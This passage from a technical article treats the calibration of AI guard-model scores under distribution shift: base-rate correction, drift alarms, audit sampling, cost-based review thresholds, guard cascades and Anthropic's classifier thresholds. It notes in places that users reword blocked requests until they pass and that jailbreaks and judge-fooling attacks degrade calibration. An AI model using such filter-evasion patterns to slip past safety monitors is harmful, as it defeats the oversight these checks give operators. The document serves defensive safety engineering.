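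An operator can partly get around these limits by fitting a separate mapping for each group of messages, for example one for English and one for Spanish. Each mapping is monotone within its group, but together they can change how messages from different groups rank against each other. If the guard model overestimates the risk of Spanish messages, a Spanish message with a raw score of 0.8 might drop to 0.5 while an English one stays at 0.7. This can improve the overall ranking, but every group needs its own calibration set with enough unsafe items to fit an offset.

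## When live traffic differs from the calibration data

A recalibrated score is accurate only for traffic that resembles the calibration set. If 30% of the calibration items with a raw score of 0.6 were unsafe, recalibration changes 0.6 to 0.30. This assumes that 30% of live messages with a raw score of 0.6 will also be unsafe. Four kinds of change can make this assumption false.

| What changes | Example | What stops being true |
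|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Half the calibration items are unsafe, but only 1% of live messages are | Each score stands for the same ratio of unsafe to safe items |
| Kind of content | The operator adds a language or replaces the assistant model | Each score stands for the same mix of topics and styles |
| Policy or labels | The operator forbids something it used to allow | The same message gets the same label |
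| Users' behaviour | People reword blocked requests until they pass | Traffic does not depend on the filter |

*Shift Happens* (2021) uses the usual statistical names for three of these changes: prior probability shift for the base rate, covariate shift for the content, and concept shift for the labels. An operator can correct for a new base rate with one line of arithmetic, but has to collect new labels when the policy changes.

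### Correcting for a new base rate

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message with score *s* is unsafe, where *b* is the base rate:

*P*(unsafe | *s*) / *P*(safe | *s*) = [*P*(*s* | unsafe) / *P*(*s* | safe)] · *b* / (1 − *b*)

The ratio in square brackets is how much more common the score is among unsafe items than among safe ones. If that ratio is the same in the calibration set and in live traffic, only the last factor changes. The operator can then divide out the old factor and multiply by the new one. For a score *p* that was calibrated at a base rate of *b*₀, the odds at a live base rate of *b*₁ are:

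live odds = *p* / (1 − *p*) · (1 − *b*₀) / *b*₀ · *b*₁ / (1 − *b*₁)

If a score of 0.90 was calibrated on data where half the items are unsafe, but only 1% of live items are unsafe, the corrected probability is 0.083. The score's odds of 9 are divided by the calibration data's odds of 1 and multiplied by the live odds of 1/99, which gives 1/11. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment step by step.

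Counting items gives the same answer. Suppose the calibration set has 500 unsafe and 500 safe items, and 90 of the unsafe items (18%) and 10 of the safe ones (2%) score 0.90. Among 10,000 live messages, 100 are unsafe and 9,900 are safe. At the same rates, 18 unsafe and 198 safe messages score 0.90, so 8.3% of the messages with that score are unsafe.

| Score calibrated at a 50% base rate | Probability at 10% | Probability at 1% | Probability at 0.1% |
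|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The correction subtracts the same amount from every logit difference (4.6 for a base rate of 1%), so it doesn't change how messages rank. An operator can instead keep the original scores and convert the threshold. At a base rate of 1%, an operator who wants to flag messages with a live risk of at least 2% would set the threshold at 0.67.

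*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a perfect predictor for the old traffic needs this correction. But the score has to be calibrated before the operator corrects it. If an overconfident guard model gives 0.99 to items that are unsafe 90% of the time, the corrected probability at a 1% base rate is 0.50 when it should be 0.083.

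The operator also needs to know the live base rate. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, favour an older method that estimates it without labels. The software guesses a base rate, corrects every score to match, and uses the average corrected score as its next guess, repeating these steps until the guess settles. Alexandari and colleagues found that the method works very well if the scores are calibrated first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also warns that overconfident scores need calibration before such estimates.

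When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort an estimate of this kind. The service described earlier has a base rate of 0.1%, a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator who knows the last two figures can calculate the base rate from the share of messages flagged. But if the false-alarm rate has risen to 1.1% without the operator noticing, the same calculation gives a base rate of 0.23%, more than twice the true value.

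### Why balanced benchmarks mislead

The correction assumes that live unsafe messages get the same distribution of scores as unsafe calibration items, and likewise for safe ones. This is often reasonable in medical diagnosis, an example Alexandari and colleagues give, because a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. It is much less reasonable for a safety benchmark, because its makers choose the items.

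Many benchmarks contain harmless items that resemble dangerous ones, while most live messages are not borderline. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns that a detector may pass a smaller share of these harmless items than of typical harmless traffic. In the example above, 2% of the safe calibration items scored 0.90. If only 0.2% of live safe messages do, a live message with that score has a 48% chance of being unsafe, not 8.3%. The calibrated probability can also be too high. If live unsafe messages are subtler than the benchmark's, and 9% of them score 0.90 instead of 18%, the probability falls from 8.3% to 4.3%.

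The public sets also contain a very different share of unsafe messages from live traffic. In the seven prompt sets that Liu and colleagues used, the unsafe share runs from 13% in ToxicChat, which comes from an online chatbot demo, to 100% in two others. Before a calibration figure from such data applies to live use, it needs one adjustment using the base-rate formula and another that requires labelled live messages.

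### New kinds of content

A change in the mix of content can make a classifier miscalibrated even if everyone agrees on every label. Suppose a guard model gives a score of 0.6 to equal numbers of medical and weapons questions, and 10% of the medical questions and 90% of the weapons questions are unsafe. Calibration on this data maps a score of 0.6 to a 50% probability that a question is unsafe. If the operator then launches a health product and medical questions make up 80% of the questions scoring 0.6, only 26% of the questions with that score are unsafe.

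According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier research found that calibration degrades on new kinds of data even where accuracy partly holds up. Faulkner and colleagues tested their black-box estimators on 13 datasets, keeping each out of training in turn. Even the best pairing of estimator and guard model had an average ECE of 0.206.

A change in style alone can change a guard model's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos took responses that guard models had confidently scored as safe and checked whether the models scored any paraphrase of them as unsafe. With ordinary paraphrases, this happened for 0.25% of the responses with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 0.06% with the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. With paraphrases in styles such as legalese and pirate talk, the figures were 6.5% and 18.9%. Their consistency training, which used ordinary paraphrases, raised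 these last two figures to 10.0% and 26.9%.

### Jailbreak prompts and unfamiliar assistants

Liu and colleagues tested guard models on about 600 jailbreak prompts built with several attack methods. The table compares the models' ECE, in percent, on these prompts and on plain requests.

| Guard model | Plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Responses, shown with plain prompts | Responses, shown with jailbreak prompts |
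|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 18.0 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

Three models have much higher calibration error under attack, and the other three were already badly calibrated on plain prompts. The plain prompts are a separate set of 239, all unsafe, so the two prompt columns are only roughly comparable. The response columns are more comparable, and there the attacks made little difference on average. An operator who expects attacks therefore has good reason to screen responses as well as prompts.

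If WildGuard's F1 and ECE on the jailbreak prompts were measured on the same items, most of its calibration error comes from underconfidence, meaning that its verdicts were right more often than its confidence implied. Its F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 of the 35 points of ECE. Lowering WildGuard's confidence would make that part worse. The temperature fitted on XSTest left the ECE almost unchanged, at 34.3%.

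Calibration also depended on which assistant had written the response. Liu and colleagues split the jailbreak set by response model and kept ten groups.

| Guard model | Lowest ECE, with response model | Highest ECE, with response model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) |
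| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0% (Qwen) | 30.1% (Solar) |
| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |

Part of this spread is noise, because each group has only 33 to 69 responses. With so few responses and the study's 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of 10 to 15 points if its scores were spread out. MD-Judge's range could be mostly due to chance, but Llama Guard 2's is probably too wide for that. On responses from GPT-4, every guard model had an ECE of 0, because GPT-4 gave clear refusals that were easy to classify. An operator who replaces the assistant should therefore recheck the guard model's calibration, even if the users and the policy stay the same.

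### When the policy or the labels change

A new policy changes the correct label for individual messages, so reweighting the old labels cannot fix the mapping from scores to probabilities. The operator has to relabel the calibration set.

The same problem arises when a benchmark's labels follow a different standard from the operator's. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes 77% of that guard model's apparent misses to benchmark labels that were too strict, for example on obvious hyperbole and harmless jokes. Developers have an interest in blaming the labels, but an operator who agrees that they are too strict will get inflated scores for harmless messages after recalibrating on that benchmark.

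In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) adapt a guard model to an operator's policy without retraining it. They train two small classifiers, called probes, on the guard model's internal state and on examples labelled under the policy. One probe estimates how likely a "safe" verdict is to be wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimated chance of error exceeds 50%, the software reverses the verdict. GPT-5-Nano, a language model, labelled the examples by applying the written policy.

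In tests of three guard models on two datasets, agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations. For Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, it rose from 86.4% to 92.6%. The probes' estimates had an ECE of only 0.011 to 0.014 on data like their training data. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the guard models had passed.

A probe given only the guard model's score did much worse. For Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, it caught 22% of the items the guard missed, compared with 70% for the probe on the internal state. The guard rates many of the items it misses as "safe" with high confidence, and its score does little to distinguish them from items that are actually safe.

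### People who adapt to the filter

Users who want a forbidden answer can reword their request until something works. This produces unsafe messages with low scores, which breaks the assumptions behind both the base-rate correction and conformal thresholds based on past scores.

Suppose some users of the service with a million messages a day find a wording that scores 0.01 and send 1,000 additional unsafe messages with that wording. The number of flags stays at 10,790, but recall falls from 80% to 40% because the guard model now catches 800 of 2,000 unsafe messages. A base rate estimated from the flags would still be 0.1%, although the true rate has doubled. Refitting the mapping on recent labels helps until the users switch from that wording to another one that scores low.

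### Detecting and repairing drift

Sandoval and Topcu also use their probes as an alarm that requires no labels. If a probe is calibrated, its average estimated chance of error over all "safe" verdicts equals the share of those verdicts that are wrong, so a rise in the average suggests that more harmful messages are getting through. The software counts messages with a high estimated chance of error and raises an alarm when the count stays above its normal level.

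The test of the probe-based alarm on Llama Guard 3 used ten simulated campaigns, each drawn from a category of harm absent from the probes' training data. Each campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 campaign items had arrived. A standard test for changes in the distribution of scores also detected every campaign, slightly later (13.4%), but it raised no false alarms on 90 clean streams, compared with 14 for the probe-based alarm.

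Those rates are too coarse for a service where harm is rare. A campaign that makes up 11.5% of traffic is 115 times the service's 0.1% base rate of harm, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether the alarm would detect a doubling to 0.2%. At the measured false-alarm rate, a service with a million messages a day, or about 53 streams of the tested length, would have about eight false alarms a day.

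After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items, refits the probes, and tests them on another 300 labelled items. The new probes pass if recall and the false-alarm rate are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift. If they fail, the operator labels 300 more items and tries again, for up to four attempts in total. If all four fail, the remaining option is to fine-tune the guard model itself.

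| Result over 100 simulated episodes | |
|---|---|
| Repaired within the budget | 79 |
| Repaired at the first attempt | 64 |
| Repaired when all available data could be labelled | 87 |
| Labels per episode, median | 600 |
| Labels per episode, maximum | 1,500 |

An episode counts as "repaired" if the probes passed the test, even if recall did not improve. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 repaired episodes. The median gain over all 79 was 1.4 points, while a recall figure from 300 items has a standard error of 3 to 7 points. Sandoval and Topcu took only one episode as far as fine-tuning, and in that episode the unrepaired guard model met the standard on a larger test set.

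Repeated campaigns exposed a more serious weakness. After each repair, the software treats the new mixture of traffic as normal. In two of five sequences of campaigns, a later campaign then raised no alarm, so nobody labelled anything. The method also depends on the probes staying calibrated between repairs, which drift makes doubtful.

### When only flagged messages get labels

Alarms cannot replace labels. In most services, the labels come from reviewers who see only flagged messages, so they can show whether high scores are calibrated but provide no information about messages that were not flagged.

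Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any filter that selects items for review. The passed messages could all be safe or all be unsafe, with identical labels on the flagged messages in both cases. A method that uses only those labels must give the same answer in both cases, so to be valid in the second, it has to allow for the possibility that every passed message was unsafe.

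The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of passed messages as well. Because flagged and passed messages then have different chances of getting a label, the operator has to weight each label by one divided by that chance. For the calibration of a score bin *k*, the observed frequency becomes:

*o*ₖ = Σ (*y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ) / Σ (1 / *π*ᵢ)

The sums run over the labelled items in the bin. *y*ᵢ is 1 for an unsafe item and 0 for a safe one, and *π*ᵢ is the item's probability of being sampled.

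Suppose reviewers label all 10,790 flagged messages and 3,000 of the 989,210 that passed. They find 800 unsafe messages among the flagged ones and one among those that passed. Without weights, the estimated base rate is 5.8%. With weights, the one missed message counts as about 330, and the estimate falls to 0.11%, which is close to the true rate. The weights also matter within a bin if reviewers see some messages for reasons other than their score, such as user complaints.

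### How many audits rare harm requires

Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand passed messages is unsafe takes about 3,000 labels, as explained earlier. For any other share *ε* and confidence 1 − *δ*, an operator who finds no unsafe messages must have labelled at least

*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / ln(1/(1 − *ε*))

messages.

Recall can be poor even when only a small share of passed messages is unsafe. If that share is up to one in a thousand, the service's guard model could miss as many as 989 unsafe messages a day. It catches 800, so its recall could be as low as 45%. The model actually misses 200 a day, but proving that it misses fewer than 400, which would put recall at 67% or higher, would require labeling about 30,000 passed messages, of which around six would be unsafe.

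When so few items are unsafe, individual errors can noticeably affect the results. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a test on 945 responses, 6.5% of them harmful, in which fifteen more false alarms and one more miss lowered precision from 68.9% to 56.8%.

Sampling more heavily where harm is more likely reduces the number of labels needed. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend this for platforms that must report their moderation accuracy under EU law. In their simulations, grouping posts by a classifier's score before sampling estimated recall with far fewer labels than uniform sampling.

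Suppose 150 of the service's 200 misses are among the 10,000 passed messages with the highest scores. Labelling 1,000 of those would find about 15 misses, each representing 10. But if the operator labels 2,000 of the other 979,210 passed messages, each miss found represents about 490, and finding none could still mean there are almost 1,500. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing which messages to label avoids this problem without further assumptions. Even if there are no misses, ruling out 400 or more among all the passed messages takes at least 2,200 labels on average, at 95% confidence and with a 95% chance of success. A simple random sample needs about 7,400.

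### Auditing continuously

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random audits to adjust the review threshold as traffic arrives. Reviewers see every message whose confidence of being safe is below the threshold, plus a random share *γ* of the rest. Each unsafe message found in a random check raises the threshold, so that reviewers see more messages, while each unsafe message found in the regular reviews lowers it slightly. The random checks count 1/*γ* times as much because they cover only a share *γ* of the messages outside regular review.

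The share of unsafe messages that escape review then differs from the operator's target by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*n*, where *η* is the step size of the adjustments and *n* is the expected number of unsafe messages so far. This bound holds even if the scores are badly calibrated or users adapt to the filter. With a step size of 0.05 and random checks on 1% of messages (*γ* = 0.01), the bound for the service would be 12 percentage points after one day and 1.2 after ten. The checks would require up to 10,000 reviews a day.

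In a test on two sets of responses to harmful requests, GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and its confidence was the share of "safe" votes. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review stayed close to the target. On StrongREJECT, which includes attacks designed to fool automated judges, that share was slightly above the target for two of the three versions of the method.

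One version also recalibrates the scores from the same weighted labels, but its general calibration guarantee is too loose for rare harm. After a million messages with 1% random checks and ten score levels, the guaranteed margin is still about 0.2, which is 200 times the service's base rate. The method also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they miss an unsafe message in a random check, the threshold doesn't change, and similar messages keep passing.

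## Setting escalation thresholds from costs and review capacity

If a guard model's scores are calibrated for live traffic, an operator can calculate the escalation threshold from the costs of reviews and mistakes. Suppose a human review costs 1 unit and an unsafe message that nobody reviews costs 50. Passing a message that is unsafe with probability *p* has an expected cost of 50*p*, while reviewing it always costs 1. Review is cheaper when 50*p* is greater than 1, so the operator should escalate every message whose probability of being unsafe is above 0.02.

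With a review cost of *r* and a harm cost of *M*, the escalation threshold is *r*/*M*. The operator has to decide how many reviews one prevented harm is worth, but doesn't have to assign harm a monetary value, because only the ratio matters. At a ratio of 1 to 50, 49 of every 50 messages reviewed right at the threshold will be safe.

### Pass, review or block

The operator can also block a message without a review. If wrongly blocking a safe message costs 10, the three actions have these costs:

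| Action | Cost if unsafe | Cost if safe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50 | 0 | 50*p* |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *p*) |

Blocking has a lower expected cost than reviewing when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which happens when *p* is above 0.9. The operator should therefore pass messages below 0.02, review those between 0.02 and 0.9, and block the rest. In general, the upper threshold is 1 − *r*/*B*, where *r* is the cost of a review and *B* is the cost of a wrong block.

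Without reviewers, the operator would have to choose between passing and blocking. The two have the same expected cost, 8.3, at a probability of *B*/(*B* + *M*), or about 0.17. As reviews get more expensive, the review band narrows from both ends, and it disappears when a review costs 8.3.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

If reviewers catch only 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly block 5% of safe ones, the expected cost of a review is 1 + 10*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). The lower threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.037, and the upper one falls from 0.9 to 0.44. The upper threshold moves much further because reviewers would let through a fifth of the unsafe messages that automatic blocking would stop.

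This calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on all messages. Kotte uses a similar assumption to prove that a threshold on a calibrated error probability is the cheapest way to reach a target accuracy when a small model passes queries to a large one. The assumption nearly held for photo searches, where the large model had an F1 of 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. It is more doubtful in moderation because people also tend to disagree about borderline messages.

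If a reviewer's decision on a message with a probability of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, reviewing it has an expected cost of 16, compared with 5 for blocking it. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) proposes a router for such cases that separates uncertainty an expert could resolve from ambiguity in the item itself, and avoids sending ambiguous items to the expert. The method requires several labels per item, since one label can't show whether people would disagree.

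### Harms of different severity

If types of harm differ in cost, each needs its own threshold. Suppose an unreviewed insult costs 5, encouragement of self-harm costs 50 and instructions for a weapon cost 5,000. With a review cost of 1, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.0002.

The operator should add up the expected costs of all types before comparing the total with the cost of a review. A message with a 10% chance of being an insult, a 0.5% chance of encouraging self-harm and a 0.01% chance of containing weapon instructions is below all three thresholds. But its expected costs of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 add up to 1.25, so a review is worthwhile.

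Setting thresholds from costs requires a calibrated probability for each type of harm. An operator with a single score for "unsafe" has to use an average cost, which treats a 3% risk of an insult like a 3% risk of weapon instructions. Very low thresholds are also hard to check. Showing that fewer than 0.02% of the messages below the weapons threshold contain weapon instructions requires labeling at least about 15,000 of them.

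### What miscalibration costs at a 2% threshold

Return to the service with a million messages a day, 1,000 of them unsafe, and suppose the messages fall into five groups.

| Messages | Unsafe | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 790 | 360 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 8,000 | 240 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| 979,210 | 50 | 0.005% |

The operator can only pass a message or send it to review, reviewers are always right, and the escalation threshold is 0.02. With calibrated scores, the first three groups go to reviewers, and 200 unsafe messages pass. The table compares these results with those of three guard models that rank the groups in the same order but have miscalibrated scores.

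| Scores | Reviews | Unsafe messages passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10,790 | 200 | 20,790 |
| Overconfident (log odds three times too large) | 790 | 640 | 32,790 |
| Too high (log odds too high by 2) | 20,790 | 50 | 23,290 |
| Calibrated for a half-unsafe benchmark | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The overconfident model raises the cost by 58%, even though its ECE on this traffic is only 0.0007. It gives messages with a 10% risk a score of 0.0014, so they pass. A score of 0.02 from this model corresponds to a true risk of 21%. To escalate at a true risk of 2%, the operator would have to set the threshold at 0.0000085.

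If the operator skips the base-rate correction, as in the last row, even the safest group scores about 0.05, so every message goes to reviewers. That costs 20 times as much as reviewing nothing, which would cost 50,000.

### When reviewers can't see everything

If reviewers can take only 5,000 messages a day, the operator should send them the 5,000 with the highest scores. All four guard models would select from the same groups, since they rank the groups identically. Reviewers would see all the messages in the two highest-scoring groups and 2,210 from the third, and would find about 626 unsafe messages.

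Calibration matters for estimating how many unsafe messages remain below the escalation threshold. The sum of calibrated scores over the unreviewed messages equals the expected number of unsafe ones among them, which is 374 here. The overconfident model's scores would add up to 0.2, suggesting that reviewers had found every unsafe message.

The operator can use calibrated scores to decide whether to hire more reviewers. The next message in line has a 3% risk, so reviewing it would prevent an expected harm of 1.5 at a cost of 1. Reviewing all 5,790 messages left in that group would therefore be worthwhile. Reviewing the next group would not, because its risk is 1.5% and each review would prevent an expected harm of only 0.75.

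Limited review capacity also lowers the threshold for automatic blocking. If reviewing another message could prevent a harm of 1.5, a review slot is effectively worth 1.5 instead of 1, and the blocking threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

When harms differ in severity, the operator should rank messages by expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose weapon instructions have a severity of 5,000 and insults have a severity of 5. A message with a 0.1% chance of containing weapon instructions then has an expected harm of 5 and should be reviewed before one with a 60% chance of being an insult, which has an expected harm of 3. Miscalibrated scores can change this ranking, even if the guard model ranks messages perfectly within each type of harm.

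### The most suspicious or the least certain

Many studies send reviewers the messages with the least certain verdicts, those with a probability of "unsafe" closest to 0.5. They measure success by selective risk, the error rate among the verdicts that remain automated. AURC summarizes the curve of selective risk plotted against coverage, the share of verdicts that remain automated.

The order in which reviewers should see messages depends on what the service does with the messages they don't review. If the service never blocks automatically, a review reduces expected loss by 50*p* − 1, so reviewers should see the most suspicious messages first. If the service can block automatically, a review replaces whichever of passing and blocking has the lower expected loss.

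| Probability of "unsafe" | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.17 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 48.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Reviews are most valuable at probabilities around 0.17, where passing and blocking have the same expected loss. That point would be 0.5 only if a miss and a wrong block were equally bad, which is how they are weighted in selective risk.

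In Hu's Safety-Flag comparison, sending the least certain half of the items to reviewers lowered selective risk for every general-purpose model. The reduction, relative to sending a random half, ranged from 7.4 percentage points for OLMo-2-7B to 13.5 for Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-32B's risk fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. However, a service that handles a million messages a day would need 500,000 reviews a day to send half of them to reviewers.

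Selective risk can also be low simply because harm is rare. On the example service, passing every message without review gives a selective risk of 0.1%. After the 10,790 reviews it is 0.02%, although a fifth of the unsafe messages still get through. An operator should therefore also track the number of missed harms.

### The cheapest model at each base rate

The costs of mistakes also affect which model an operator should choose. Hu's weighted total of misses and false alarms is the average cost per message, measured in false alarms:

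*R* = (1 − *π*) · FA + *π* · *λ* · Miss

Here *π* is the base rate, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the share of harmful items missed, and *λ* the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The formula does not include human review. Hu's map shows which of the six general-purpose models has the lowest cost at each combination of base rate and miss cost.

| Cost of a miss | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
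|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B |
| 5 | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B |
| 10 | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Gemma |

The map omits two policies that need no model, flagging nothing and flagging everything. Flagging nothing costs *πλ*, which is less than OLMo's cost in all five cells that OLMo wins. At a base rate of 1% and a miss cost of 10, for example, flagging nothing costs 0.10 and OLMo costs 0.151. In the only cell that Gemma wins, flagging everything costs 0.50 and Gemma costs 0.51. A model beats both policies only in the nine cells that Qwen wins.

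Dedicated guard models do somewhat better when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1% and a miss cost of 10, Llama Guard 3 has a cost of 0.082, which is lower than the cost of flagging nothing. This figure uses the rates Hu measured, which exclude the Ethics benchmark.

The map stops at a miss cost of 10 and a base rate of 1%. At the example service's base rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to cost at least about 200 times as much as a false alarm for any of the six models to beat flagging nothing. These results use each model's default verdict and false-alarm rates from balanced benchmarks, which may be higher than on ordinary traffic. A model that ranks items well could have a lower total cost at a higher threshold, so the map can't show which model would be best after tuning.

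### Deferring to a larger guard model

A larger guard model can replace the human reviewer. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) tests this with a cascade in which a small guard model classifies every input and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger model. The study covers 18 models from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner families on ten harm-detection benchmarks. The models' ECE ranged from 6% to 28% before recalibration. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression reduced it to below 2.5% in most cases.

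A cascade from a 2-billion to an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cut inference cost by 55%, to 45% of the cost of using the larger model alone. If cost is proportional to model size, running the small model on every input accounts for 25 of those 45 percentage points. The other 20 would cover sending about one input in five to the larger model.

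The comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model alone doesn't show how much of the saving comes from calibration. Temperature scaling doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a threshold tuned on raw scores could defer the same inputs. Recalibration helps mainly when the operator wants to calculate the threshold from costs or reuse it for another model.

When harm is rare, accuracy has the same weakness as selective risk. On the example service, a cascade could miss every harmful message and still have an accuracy within one percentage point of the larger model's. Deferring only uncertain verdicts doesn't catch harmful messages that the small model confidently labels safe. If a message has an 8% risk of being harmful, the small model's "safe" verdict has a confidence of 0.92, so a rule that defers verdicts below 0.9 would let it stand, while the cost-based rule would escalate the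 message.

The saving reported for a cascade depends on whether the study counts the small model's cost on escalated queries. Kotte reports that a cascade cut costs by 31%, with the large model costing 3.02 times as much per query as the small one. But Kotte's formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has already processed it. The reported cost implies that about 53% of queries were escalated. Including the small model's cost for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

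In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a separate router to choose between a small and a large guard model. They note that small models often do worse on hard examples, so the router has to identify the few inputs that need the large one.

### Training a second model to choose what people see

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to decide which moderation verdicts a person should check. A general-purpose language model first answers whether content violates a policy, choosing from "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". The second model, a simple linear one, estimates the probability that this answer is right. Its inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers, the first model's stated confidence and whether the answer was inconclusive. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to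 a reviewer.

The two inconclusive answers also help the operator decide who should see an item. An item with missing evidence goes to a senior reviewer, while an unclear definition suggests that the policy needs work.

Bachar and colleagues tested seven models on English texts from OpenAI's moderation set and nine on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the best single token-probability measure detected wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.84, and the second model raised this to 0.93. The second model gave almost no benefit for GPT-4o on the texts, and it lowered AUROC from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the videos. When the researchers removed one group of inputs at a time, the token probabilities usually mattered most, but removing stated confidence also raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%.

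The study sets the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. It bases the first on reviewers' time and the second on the business lost when customers leave. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the reported cost was $127 without review, $132 with the best single measure and $38 with the second model. The formula behind these figures is:

cost = *c*ₑ · missed errors + (*c*ᵣ − *c*ₑ) · caught errors + *c*ᵣ · needless reviews

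Here *c*ₑ is the cost of an error and *c*ᵣ is the cost of a review. The expression double-counts the benefit of catching an error, because a caught error already drops out of the first term and the second term subtracts its cost again.

Counting each error once removes most of the reported saving. The test had 150 wrong verdicts, so a cost of $127 without review implies about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review. The reported figures imply that 148 reviews, costing about $80, caught around 100 errors. The other 50 errors cost about $42, bringing the total to roughly $123 instead of the reported $38. For the other six models tested on the texts, the same calculation gives totals between $128 and $164, so trusting every verdict would have cost no more. The second model was still better at selecting verdicts for review than the best single measure, which would have cost about $219 for GPT-4o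 mini.

The double counting also halves the threshold for review. At these prices, a review is worth its cost only if the verdict has at least a 64% chance of being wrong, but the formula sets the threshold at 32%.

Even with corrected costs, the study provides little evidence about safety thresholds near 0.02. Bachar and colleagues varied the ratio of review cost to error cost only between 0.4 and 0.9 and assumed that all errors cost the same. They also left out dedicated guard models because those models' categories did not match the study's. The text test had only 150 wrong verdicts and the video test only 45, so it would be hard to tell a 1% risk of error from a 3% risk.

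### How Anthropic sets its thresholds

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-stage classifier that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an early version, a small classifier screens every exchange between a user and the assistant, and a larger one checks the exchanges that the small one flags. The researchers set the larger classifier's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They set the small classifier's threshold to flag "the vast majority" of examples from internal tests in which people tried to break the system. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier.

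The later production version replaces the small classifier with a probe that uses Claude's internal state and adds almost no compute. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two logits, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In a month-long test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

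Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The cost formula supports this. If a second check costs a thousandth as much as a human review and always catches the harm, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.02 to 0.00002.

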